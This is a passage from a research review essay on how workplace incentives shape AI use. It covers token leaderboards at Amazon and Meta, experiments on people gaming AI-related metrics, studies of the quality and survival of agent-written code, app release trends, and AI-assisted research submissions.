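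Amazon shut KiroRank down in late May, on May 29 according to the Miami Herald. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said the board had been introduced with good intentions but had added to the company's costs, and told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." A company spokesperson described KiroRank as an informal tracker built by a group of employees, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). Meta had already removed its own board a day after the news site The Information reported the token totals. Since employees built both boards, they show what public ranking can do without a bonus.

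By June, some employers were capping staff use of AI, including Meta, Uber and AT&T (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Uber set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month after spending its whole 2026 AI budget in four months (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). In October, Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers to encourage them to use AI but also to recognise when it doesn't help (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Amazon has kept its AI metrics, according to the headline of Tilo (2026), *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*.

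These accounts rely on a small number of employees, most of them anonymous, and nobody has published an estimate of how many of the tokens were wasted. They show that gaming happened at several large companies, but not how common it was.

### The case for a push

Managers had a reason to encourage AI use. Gil Luria, a technology analyst who criticised Amazon's leaderboard, also told Roytburg that people are set in their ways and that most won't try something new without an incentive. The medical-device company's experience supports this. About one employee in seven tried the assistant when it was made available, and the share who had tried it more than tripled in the month after the order. But the company kept a target in place throughout the study, so it is impossible to say how many people would have kept using the assistant without one.

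Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive. That may be true of this engineer, who presumably had good uses for the tokens. But by Goodhart's law, the link between heavy use and good work is likely to weaken once a leaderboard rewards the use itself.

One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted the usage itself, because records of people working with AI could help train its next coding model. This is speculation, but if it is right, some of the apparent waste was useful to Meta.

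Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had a better experience. In 2025 it built a token leaderboard, the first Gergely knows of, to encourage engineers to experiment. The company later renamed it a "usage dashboard" because it did not want people to compete. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, asks the heaviest users what they are working on, and an automatic cut-off stops anyone whose spending suddenly jumps. Thawar says the cut-off has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's systems. He is describing his own policy, but people plausibly pad their numbers less when somebody is likely to ask about them.

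### Writing for an AI judge

Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells an AI coding agent, argued in Rogelberg's article that firms should rank people by how much they produce instead of by how many tokens they use. Output is closer to what the firm wants, but people can change their output to suit a measure too.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested how people write when they expect an AI to grade them. In November 2024 they recruited 208 people in the United States through an online platform and asked each to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. They paid participants $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. They told 105 participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a graduate student would. The grading criteria for both groups were that captions should be interesting, effortful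 and accurate.

The people who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229 in the other group, a difference of 27.8% of a standard deviation. They pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group, which suggests they used outside tools more. At a given length, their captions were worse by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on the grader.

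ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions from 0 to 9. The words "at a given length" matter because the grades were mixed before adjusting for length. The students graded the group that expected ChatGPT slightly higher (5.07 against 4.97), while ChatGPT graded that group lower (6.05 against 6.32).

The students' grades rose by about one point for every 100 extra characters, so the group's 22 extra characters should have raised its grade by about 0.22 points. Its actual lead was 0.10, so something else about its captions lowered its grade by about 0.12. That is a small loss, and a reader who wanted more detail might reasonably prefer the longer captions. The students' grades also did not differ significantly between the groups when Almog and colleagues looked separately at captions with and without pasted text.

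The experiment shows that people may change how they work when a machine replaces a human judge, even if the criteria and the bonus stay the same. Employers will be tempted to make that replacement because it saves money. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day's work on the program, while the graduate students cost $6,480. But nobody paid the participants by the character, and each wrote exactly 20 captions, so the extra length was not a response to a volume target.

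### Illustrators who stopped early

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied when people decide a piece of work is finished. They asked 219 professional and student artists to make two illustrations of passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. A treatment group of 168 worked without AI on the first and could use an AI image generator on the second. The other 51 did both without AI. At least five experts, who did not know whether an artist had used AI, scored each picture from 0 to 100. Every artist received 100 yuan, and the best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

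Access to AI cut working time by an average of 24 minutes. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Artists who used AI reached a score of 53 after 15 minutes, which had taken them an hour without it. After about an hour with AI, further work brought no measurable improvement, and many artists stopped around then.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a significant number of artists sacrificed quality to save time. 36% produced a worse picture with AI than without it, and most of these artists (30% of the whole group) also spent less time on it.

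The 36% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. An artist's score varies from one picture to the next, and in the group without AI the correlation between the two scores was only 0.43. If AI had made no difference, about half of the artists would have done worse on the second picture by chance. Among those who used AI, time spent was almost uncorrelated with the final score, so stopping early probably didn't lower most artists' scores much.

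The evidence on effort is stronger. The artists were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had improved the picture less, and this was equally true with and without AI. With AI, they reached that point sooner, even with a prize a hundred times the basic fee on offer. Being paid by the picture would give them another reason to stop and start the next one, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

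### Paying for originality and for results

Rewards also affect how much AI text people keep. Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two trials for *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, asking 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a product pitch for a camera. Half of each group had to consult an AI assistant at least once, and the other half wrote without one. Within each half, some people could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality.

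Among people with AI, those who could earn the originality bonus wrote pitches that differed more from one another on six of the seven main measures. Their stories also differed more, but not by a statistically significant amount. They copied less from the AI, which supplied 67% of the three-word sequences in the median pitch, compared with 87% when the bonus was for technical quality. The technical quality of their writing was somewhat lower.

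Competition may explain part of the difference, since only the most original entries earned an originality bonus, while everyone who met a set standard earned the quality bonus. Copying less also does not necessarily mean checking more, because a writer can rephrase a sentence without asking whether it is true. Still, the reduced copying is evidence that people will change what the AI gives them when they have a reason to.

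Han and Yi (2026), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption*, provide the clearest result against the worry that stronger incentives harm AI-assisted work. They ran a laboratory experiment at Peking University with 289 participants, mostly students. Each participant corrected a news article, predicted which online videos would get more views, and divided a charity's budget between projects. Han and Yi let 208 of them use an AI assistant for a fee of 0.25 yuan per task.

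They also randomly assigned everyone to one of three pay schemes. Under fixed pay, participants got a set amount for reaching an easy minimum standard. Under performance pay, the amount rose with their score, and under tournament pay, it depended on their rank in a group of ten. The table shows the results, adjusted for participants' characteristics.

| | Fixed pay | Performance pay | Tournament |
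|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks in which people with access used AI | 44.8% | 15.3 points higher | 12.2 points higher |
| Effect of AI access on score, including quality (standard deviations) | +0.42 | +0.69 | +0.89 |
| Effect of AI access on amount produced (standard deviations) | +0.42 | +0.67 | +1.00 |

Access to AI raised both quality and quantity under every pay scheme. The gains looked larger when pay depended on results, but only the tournament's advantage over fixed pay was statistically significant, and only after the adjustments. The measure of quantity is also crude, since it is word count for two of the three tasks.

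One participant on fixed pay in Han and Yi's experiment said there was no need to keep improving an answer, so they aimed to produce something acceptable quickly. This complicates the previous section's case for a flat wage, in which people paid that way still do some careful work. Participants on fixed pay in this experiment had little reason to do more than the minimum. Han and Yi could pay for results without much harm because they had scoring rules that captured a good part of the work's quality, which many managers don't have.

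### The missing experiment

These studies provide much better evidence about gaming than about checking.

| Study | What people were rewarded for | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Reaching a number of queries | Gaming the count, alongside some useful use |
| Leaderboards described by Gergely and Roytburg | Rank by tokens used | Gaming the count |
| Almog and colleagues | Captions that ranked highly | Longer text and more pasting |
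| Chen and colleagues | The best illustrations | Stopping earlier |
| Jo and Raghavan | Originality or technical quality | Less copying when originality paid |
| Han and Yi | A minimum standard, a score or a rank | Producing more and better work |

The query mandate and the leaderboards rewarded people for using a tool more, not for finishing more work. The four experiments examined finished work but rewarded people mainly for its quality. None of them measured how carefully people checked what the AI had written. People who pasted more text or stopped sooner may have checked less, but someone who pastes a paragraph may have read it closely, and an illustrator may stop because the picture is done.

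None of these studies isolated the effect of a volume incentive, and neither did the software company with the doubling target, which gave everyone the same goal. Doing so would take a fairly simple experiment. Researchers would give everyone the same AI tool and kind of task, pay some people per item delivered and others a flat wage or a bonus for accuracy, and record how long each person spent checking and how many errors remained.

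## Does more AI-written code produce more useful software?

Before new code helps anyone, a developer or an AI writes it, colleagues review and merge it, the team repairs and maintains it, the company releases it, and people use it. A count of merged PRs covers only the first two stages. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 follow AI-written code into later stages.

### A company that doubled its output of PRs

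He et al. studied records from the software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged PRs. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active at both times increased their average by slightly more, so new hires do not explain the rise.

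AI may not have caused all of this increase, because the target and other company-wide changes could also have raised output. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on developers having started to use AI in different months. The method measures how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same.

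Suppose a developer goes from 20 PRs a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues in the comparison group go from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. Pressure from the target affects both groups and cancels out. The method assumes that without AI the developer's output would have grown at the same rate as the colleagues'. Adopters' output was not growing faster than their colleagues' before they started using AI, which supports the assumption, but some may have decided to work differently in the same month they started.

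By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with the amount of use. At the usage levels of April 2026, output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI, which He and colleagues treat as their main, conservative estimate. Most of that gain comes from the link between heavier use and higher output, which may exist because productive developers use AI more. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the gain is about 22%. Two stricter versions of the method, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started using AI, put that average at 14% and 18%. Neither figure is statistically significant at the 5% level, and by early 2026 few such people were left to compare with.

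The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose for all developers at once. Better models may have helped everyone, including people whose AI use the company didn't log, but how much they helped can't be determined from the data. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by 1.5 to 2.09.

Other firms would probably see smaller gains. This company set no limit on tokens, encouraged experiments and had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. Spending on Claude Code, one of the company's two AI tools, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending on it per PR rose more than tenfold, to about $20, which is still far less than an hour of an engineer's time costs.

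The weak result in older code may help explain why AI slowed developers down in a well-known experiment. In that early 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (METR, 2026). In a repeat that began in August 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

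### Did the engineers game the count?

He and colleagues made four checks for signs that developers had raised the number of PRs without doing more work:

- If people were responding to pressure, output should have jumped across the company soon after the announcement. It barely moved then, and rose as individual developers began to use AI.
- If people were splitting their work into smaller pieces, PRs should have shrunk. The median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.
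- If people were padding, the extra PRs should have been mostly routine jobs. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 1.8 times as many PRs overall, but 2.1 times as many for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes.
- If people were just working longer, active days should account for the gain. They rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, which explains at most a fifth of it.

These checks make crude gaming like the repeated queries at the medical-device company unlikely, but subtler inflation is harder to rule out. Language models tend to write long-winded code, and PRs at this company grew in lines but not in the number of files they touched. He and colleagues also sorted PRs by type using their titles and branch names, and AI tools title their work more regularly than people do, which could affect the sorting. None of the checks measures what the added code accomplished.

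### What happened to review

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by automating review.

| Share of PRs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

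The share that people approved without writing anything stayed at about 50%.

For every 100 PRs the company handled before, it now handles about 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. The number with a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but their share of all PRs fell from 39% to about 21%. How much that matters depends on whether automated reviewers catch the errors that people would have caught.

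Projects can adopt agents without thinning human review. In *Augmentation with Dilution*, Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026) studied 11,097 open-source repositories and found that review became 5.3% deeper after projects adopted agents. Part of the reason may be that volunteers who maintain a public project have no manager counting their merges, though volunteer projects and workplaces differ in many other ways.

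Vendor data also suggest that review is a bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which a 98% rise in merged pull requests coincided with 91% more review time and no improvement in delivery. This deserves little weight because the figures are second-hand and AI may not have caused the changes.

At the company with the doubling target, the share of PRs that were reverts (PRs that cancel an earlier one) stayed flat or fell slightly, and it did not rise among developers who had started using AI. If thinner review had let much more bad code through, that share should have risen. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written PR than after other PRs. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general,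 not just fixing more bugs.

This counts against the worry, because quality did not collapse where one would expect it to. The company had a public target for volume, code that was easy to produce, and overloaded reviewers.

Reverts are a coarse measure, however. Engineers revert a change when somebody notices a serious fault and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. They usually patch small bugs instead, and seldom revert code just because it is hard to understand or no customer wanted the feature. The share of PRs that are reverts can also fall while their number rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, among 1.8 times as many PRs, and customers are affected by the number of faults rather than the percentage. The growth in bug fixes is also ambiguous because, without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could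 not tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new AI-written ones.

### How merged code holds up

Researchers can study open-source projects more closely because the full history of the code is public. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for PRs that somebody had to repair within 30 days. They searched for later fixes to the same files, then used a language model, tested against human judgement, to decide whether each fix corrected something the earlier PR had introduced. Such a fix followed 3.68% of 2,012 merged agent PRs and 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs as for human ones, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39.

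The relative difference is large, but the rates are low, so higher volume can outweigh it. Suppose AI lets a team merge 200 PRs instead of 100, and that these rates apply. Faulty merges rise from 2.3 to 7.4, while sound ones rise from 97.7 to 192.6. The team is better off unless each faulty merge destroys as much value as about 19 sound ones create, which is a wide margin for most software. This calculation leaves out faults that nobody found within a month and the work of reviewing another hundred PRs. However, the agent that wrote the original PR also opened 69.6% of the fixes, so people did not have to write most of them.

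In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers later changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but they changed agent-written lines to correct a fault at a 46% higher rate. Agent contributions also introduced more security weaknesses. Across projects, each extra 10 percentage points of changes merged without review was associated with a maintenance burden about 6% higher for agent code. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, so this does not prove that review would have prevented the faults.

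*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a similar study, came to a more favourable conclusion. It followed 648,959 lines in 215 repositories and found no sign that agent code is "disposable", meaning that developers merge it quickly and rewrite it soon afterwards. Agent-written lines were 17% less likely than human-written ones to be changed at any given moment when every PR counted equally, but the difference was not significant when every line counted equally, which let a few huge PRs dominate. Corrections made up 35.6% of the changes to agent code and 32.5% of the changes to human code, a much smaller gap than Xia and Miller's results would suggest.

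Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers analysed their data in 88 different ways. Code from Devin, an autonomous agent, looked shorter-lived than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when they treated every line as independent, but in only 3 after they accounted for the way one commit (a saved bundle of changes) often alters many lines at once. They also reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the result about corrections depended on how bug fixes were identified. Rules that look for words such as "fix" in a commit's description agreed poorly with human judges, whereas language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller had relied mainly on rules and used a language model for unclear cases, although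 their labels closely matched a human's in a sample of 100.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bugs back to the PRs that introduced them and finds no sign that agent PRs carry a higher risk. The same problem weakens this result, because the paper identifies bug fixes by keywords.

How long code survives is an ambiguous sign of quality. Developers may leave code alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Some researchers therefore examine the code itself with static-analysis tools, which inspect a program without running it and warn of likely problems. These tools can also score complexity, roughly how hard the program's branches and nested conditions are to follow.

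In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used such a tool to compare projects that had adopted agents with similar projects that had not, adjusting for the amount of code. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI coding tools, monthly commits rose by 36%, warnings by 18% and complexity by 35%. In 167 projects that already used AI in their code editors, commits rose by only 4%, which was not statistically significant, but complexity again rose by 35%. Warnings rose by about as much as in the first group, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Complexity in this second group was already unusually high two months before the agents arrived, so agents cannot be responsible for all of it.

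Xia and Miller describe a similar result for 807 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but warnings and complexity stayed higher and eventually slowed the projects down.

A warning does not necessarily indicate a bug, and many warnings later disappear. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 22.7% of the issues agents introduced were still in the latest version of the code. Complexity matters mainly if it makes the next developer's job harder. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment, tested directly whether code written with AI has this effect. Developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Other developers then extended that code without AI.

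Across 151 participants, almost all of them professionals, the experiment found no consistent advantage or disadvantage for the AI-assisted code. It covered only one feature in one application, so it cannot show what happens after years of accumulated changes. The lead researcher also works for CodeScene, which sells code-analysis tools. Still, this is the only study here that randomly assigned the code to its next developer.

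The evidence suggests that agent-written code needs somewhat more correction than human code, but that the extra correction is far too small to cancel a doubling of output in ordinary software. Much of this evidence concerns agents from 2025, which were weaker than current ones. Error rates may have fallen since then, but developers may also be giving agents harder work and reading less of the code.

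### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using Microsoft's records and public traces to see when each adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because developers in a comparison group from the same year might have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

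Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised commits by about 40%. The total gain was about 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. The gain shrank at later stages of production.

| Measure, about six months after adoption | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
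| Commits | 2.8 |
| PRs opened | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a packaged version of the software that people can install. The 30% increase in releases is less certain than the increase in commits. Claude Code was the only agent whose effect on releases was clearly above zero, and its adopters may be unusually skilled. Counting releases could also understate the gain, because releases vary in size. A team that releases monthly will still publish twelve a year if each release contains twice as many improvements.

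Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to build. The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Above 1, enough of one input can raise output without limit. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so more output from one stage does little to make up for a shortage of human effort in the next.

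If *A* is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, *H* is the factor by which human effort grows and *w* is the weight of the earlier stage, then output grows by the factor

[*wA*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*)*H*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

With *σ* = 0.25, *ρ* (rho) is −3. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, AI raises the code input to 2.8 times its old level, and human effort stays fixed. Output then rises by about 24%. An infinite supply of AI-written code would raise it by only 26%. If human effort grew by half alongside the 2.8-fold increase in code, output would rise by 80%. Once code is plentiful, a firm gains far more from extra reviewing and planning than from extra code.

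Equal weights make the bottleneck look tighter than the data suggest. The best fit gives the earlier stage a weight of 0.75, so the same 2.8-fold increase raises output at the next stage by 52%. But the gain shrinks with each stage, to 29% after two and 19% after three.

The estimate of 0.25 is rough. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to the figures for code completion alone, assumed that every stage works the same way and held human effort fixed. They call the result suggestive. Agents also led to more PRs than the model predicted, because they help with the later stages as well as with writing code. Human effort limits output only at the stages where people still have to supply it, and the company with the doubling target similarly gave much of its reviewing to AI.

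### From releases to users

More software has reached the public. Apple's App Store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google's Play Store, new apps declined for a long time, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no such increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

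Total use of new software has not risen. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, using ratings instead of downloads for Apple's store. The totals for Apple and Google were roughly the same in 2024 and 2025, and the total for Chrome kept falling, as it had before. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

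Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the extra apps brought consumers no benefit through better matches with their tastes. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rose by a third. An app built for a family or a small club can also be useful without getting ten ratings. But apps like these cannot have added much to total use, since the totals did not grow.

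AI has greatly increased the amount of code, and most of that code holds up reasonably well after the merge. Releases have risen much less, and early use of new apps has not risen. Developers may be publishing apps that they have not tested or improved enough. People's attention could also be the limit, since they have limited time for apps and find new ones through the same crowded rankings. The download figures fit both explanations, and they cover barely a year of widespread agent use, so successful apps may still be gaining users.

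This conclusion applies only to software that the public can download. Demirer and colleagues did not cover programs that firms write for their own staff or business customers. He and colleagues had no release or customer records from the company that doubled its PRs, so it is unknown whether its customers got twice as much useful software, or any more at all.

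## Has AI lowered the quality of research papers and office documents?

Research papers are easier to judge than most software because journals and conferences ask experts to evaluate them. Universities have also long judged scientists by throughput. Many count publications when they hire and promote, and some pay a bonus for each paper in a listed journal. If AI and counting publications together favour volume over quality, the effect should be visible in research.

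### How many more papers?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from the archives arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

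To detect AI use, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and identified the words it used more often than the originals did. They then used the words in each new abstract to estimate what share of its sentences AI had modified, and flagged the paper if the share was above 10%. They counted an author as an AI user from the first flagged paper onwards.

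Authors who started using AI increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, compared with authors who had no papers flagged for AI use. The gains ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors whose names and institutions suggested they were native English speakers to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names who worked in Asia. Many of these authors in Asia take longer to write in English, so they have more to gain from AI's help.

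The detector makes mistakes and probably misses AI text that authors have edited heavily. It analyzes only abstracts and cannot identify which co-author used the AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between its scores and those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. The correlation with another detector was only 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the archive.

A more serious problem is how they dated the start of AI use, according to Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, with random variation, and never uses AI. A useless detector flags 20% of papers at random. The month before the first flag cannot contain a flagged paper, and a month with few papers is more likely to meet that condition. If the number of papers follows a Poisson distribution (the standard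 model for random counts), average output in that month is 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 papers. Later months are under no such restriction and average 1 paper. The author's output therefore seems to rise by 25% when nothing has changed. If the detector flags a share *p* of papers, the false rise is

1 / (1 − *p*) − 1

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and got an average rise of about 43% when they flagged papers with an AI detector. They got 45% when they instead flagged abstracts containing the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find", and 35% when they flagged papers at random. The detector produced a rise of 12% even in a period before ChatGPT existed.

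Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, reply that this problem is real but explains only part of the increase. In one new test, they identified AI users from papers posted in 2023 and compared those users' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strictly they defined AI use. This test has no comparison group, so general growth in submissions could account for some of the rise. In another test, they still found a rise of 7%, even though the comparison group included future AI users, which biases the result downwards. These figures are a better guide than the original 36% to 60%, though they do not claim that AI caused the increase.

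The gap between native and second-language authors is also less certain than it first appeared. The false rise grows with *p*, so it would be larger for any group whose abstracts the detector flags more often, which could easily include authors who rely on AI to polish their English.

More recent counts show faster growth. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that arXiv received 230,322 papers between January and August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. Listings in mathematics grew by 33.5%, and the number of authors with at least five mathematics papers in those eight months rose by 82%. These figures measure only volume. AI has become good at mathematics, so many of the additional papers may contain real results.

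### When complex writing became a bad sign

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether the style of an abstract still predicts what happens to the paper. They measured complexity with a standard readability formula, reversed so that harder text scores higher:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

Adding a tenth of a syllable to the average word raises the score about as much as adding eight words to the average sentence. The formula does not measure what the words mean.

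Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024, while the opposite was true among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations showed the same pattern.

Polished writing should become a weaker sign of good work when it takes almost no effort to produce, but that alone wouldn't make it a bad sign. A likely explanation is that AI tends to write complex prose, so the most complex abstracts in the AI-assisted group came from authors who left most of the writing to it. Those authors may have put less work into the research too. Reviewers may also dislike the style.

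Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". But in their own results, reviewers gave these papers lower scores, which suggests that the language often fails to hide the weak contributions.

The reversal comes from comparing AI-assisted papers with one another, so it cannot show whether they are worse on average than other papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compares AI-assisted papers with other papers at the same conference in 2024 and 2025 and finds that the AI-assisted ones received lower average ratings.

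### What one journal received

The editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, could examine papers that were never published. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so AI-assisted submissions account for more than the whole increase.

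Pangram, a commercial AI detector, scored each abstract. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release. A desk rejection is an editor's decision to turn a paper down without sending it to reviewers.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk rejections | Invitations to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
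| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with light AI use did at least as well as those with almost none, while papers with heavy use did much worse. Gartenberg and colleagues report a gap of nearly 30 percentage points in desk rejections between papers above and below 30% AI use, but by their own counts the rates were 61.8% above that line and 42.7% below it, a difference of 19 points.

They also report a sharp fall in "writing quality", which deserves less weight. Their main measure is the readability formula that Kusumegi and colleagues used, by which the average abstract was 1.28 standard deviations harder to read in January 2026 than in January 2021. But AI-written abstracts were also more specific, hedged less and used the passive voice less. Thiel (2026) objects in *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review* that the formula rewards an Anglo-American taste for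 short sentences and common words, and cannot measure the depth of an argument. The objection is fair. In the preprint data, among papers with no sign of AI, those with harder abstracts were more likely to be published.

The editors' decisions are stronger evidence, because editors are supposed to judge the ideas. Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that editors recognised the papers as AI-written. But editors could have disliked the prose without knowing where it came from, so style may still have influenced their decisions.

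AI use may also not be the reason the papers were weak. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, those with higher AI scores were no longer significantly more likely to be rejected. Thiel concludes that the difference comes entirely from who uses AI heavily, which is plausible but stronger than the evidence supports. The journal received its 6,957 submissions from 11,887 authors, so few authors can have submitted several papers that included both high and low AI scores, and a real effect could be hard to detect. The cause makes little difference to the editors' workload, since they have to read the weak papers either way.

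The hoped-for benefit of AI to second-language authors did not appear at this journal. Teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after adjusting for AI use and readability. Using AI did not narrow the gap.

### Did counting publications make it worse?

Gartenberg and colleagues also roughly compared people who had the same AI tools but different incentives, a comparison missing from studies of software companies. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in selected journals, which now include *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals. The researchers took this as a sign that a school rewards publication counts, and matched 48 such schools with 48 others that had published equally often before 2005.

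After ChatGPT's release, schools that had responded to the ranking increased their submissions by about 0.1 papers per month more than their matched schools did, or 1.2 papers per school per year. Papers with AI scores above 15% made up all of the difference. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference fell to 0.07 papers per month and was only marginally significant.

This supports the claim that counting encourages people to use AI for volume, but it is weaker evidence that counting lowers quality. More than half of the extra AI-assisted papers had scores between 15% and 30%, and papers in that range did as well as those with almost no AI. A school's response to a ranking in 2005 also doesn't directly measure its incentives today. Ambitious schools might have both responded to the ranking and adopted AI sooner.

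### References to papers that do not exist

A made-up reference is an error whatever the paper's style. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a library of peer-reviewed biomedical articles. They searched for each title in two large databases and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar. Some genuine references fail this search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers attributed only failures above the pre-ChatGPT rate to AI fabrication.

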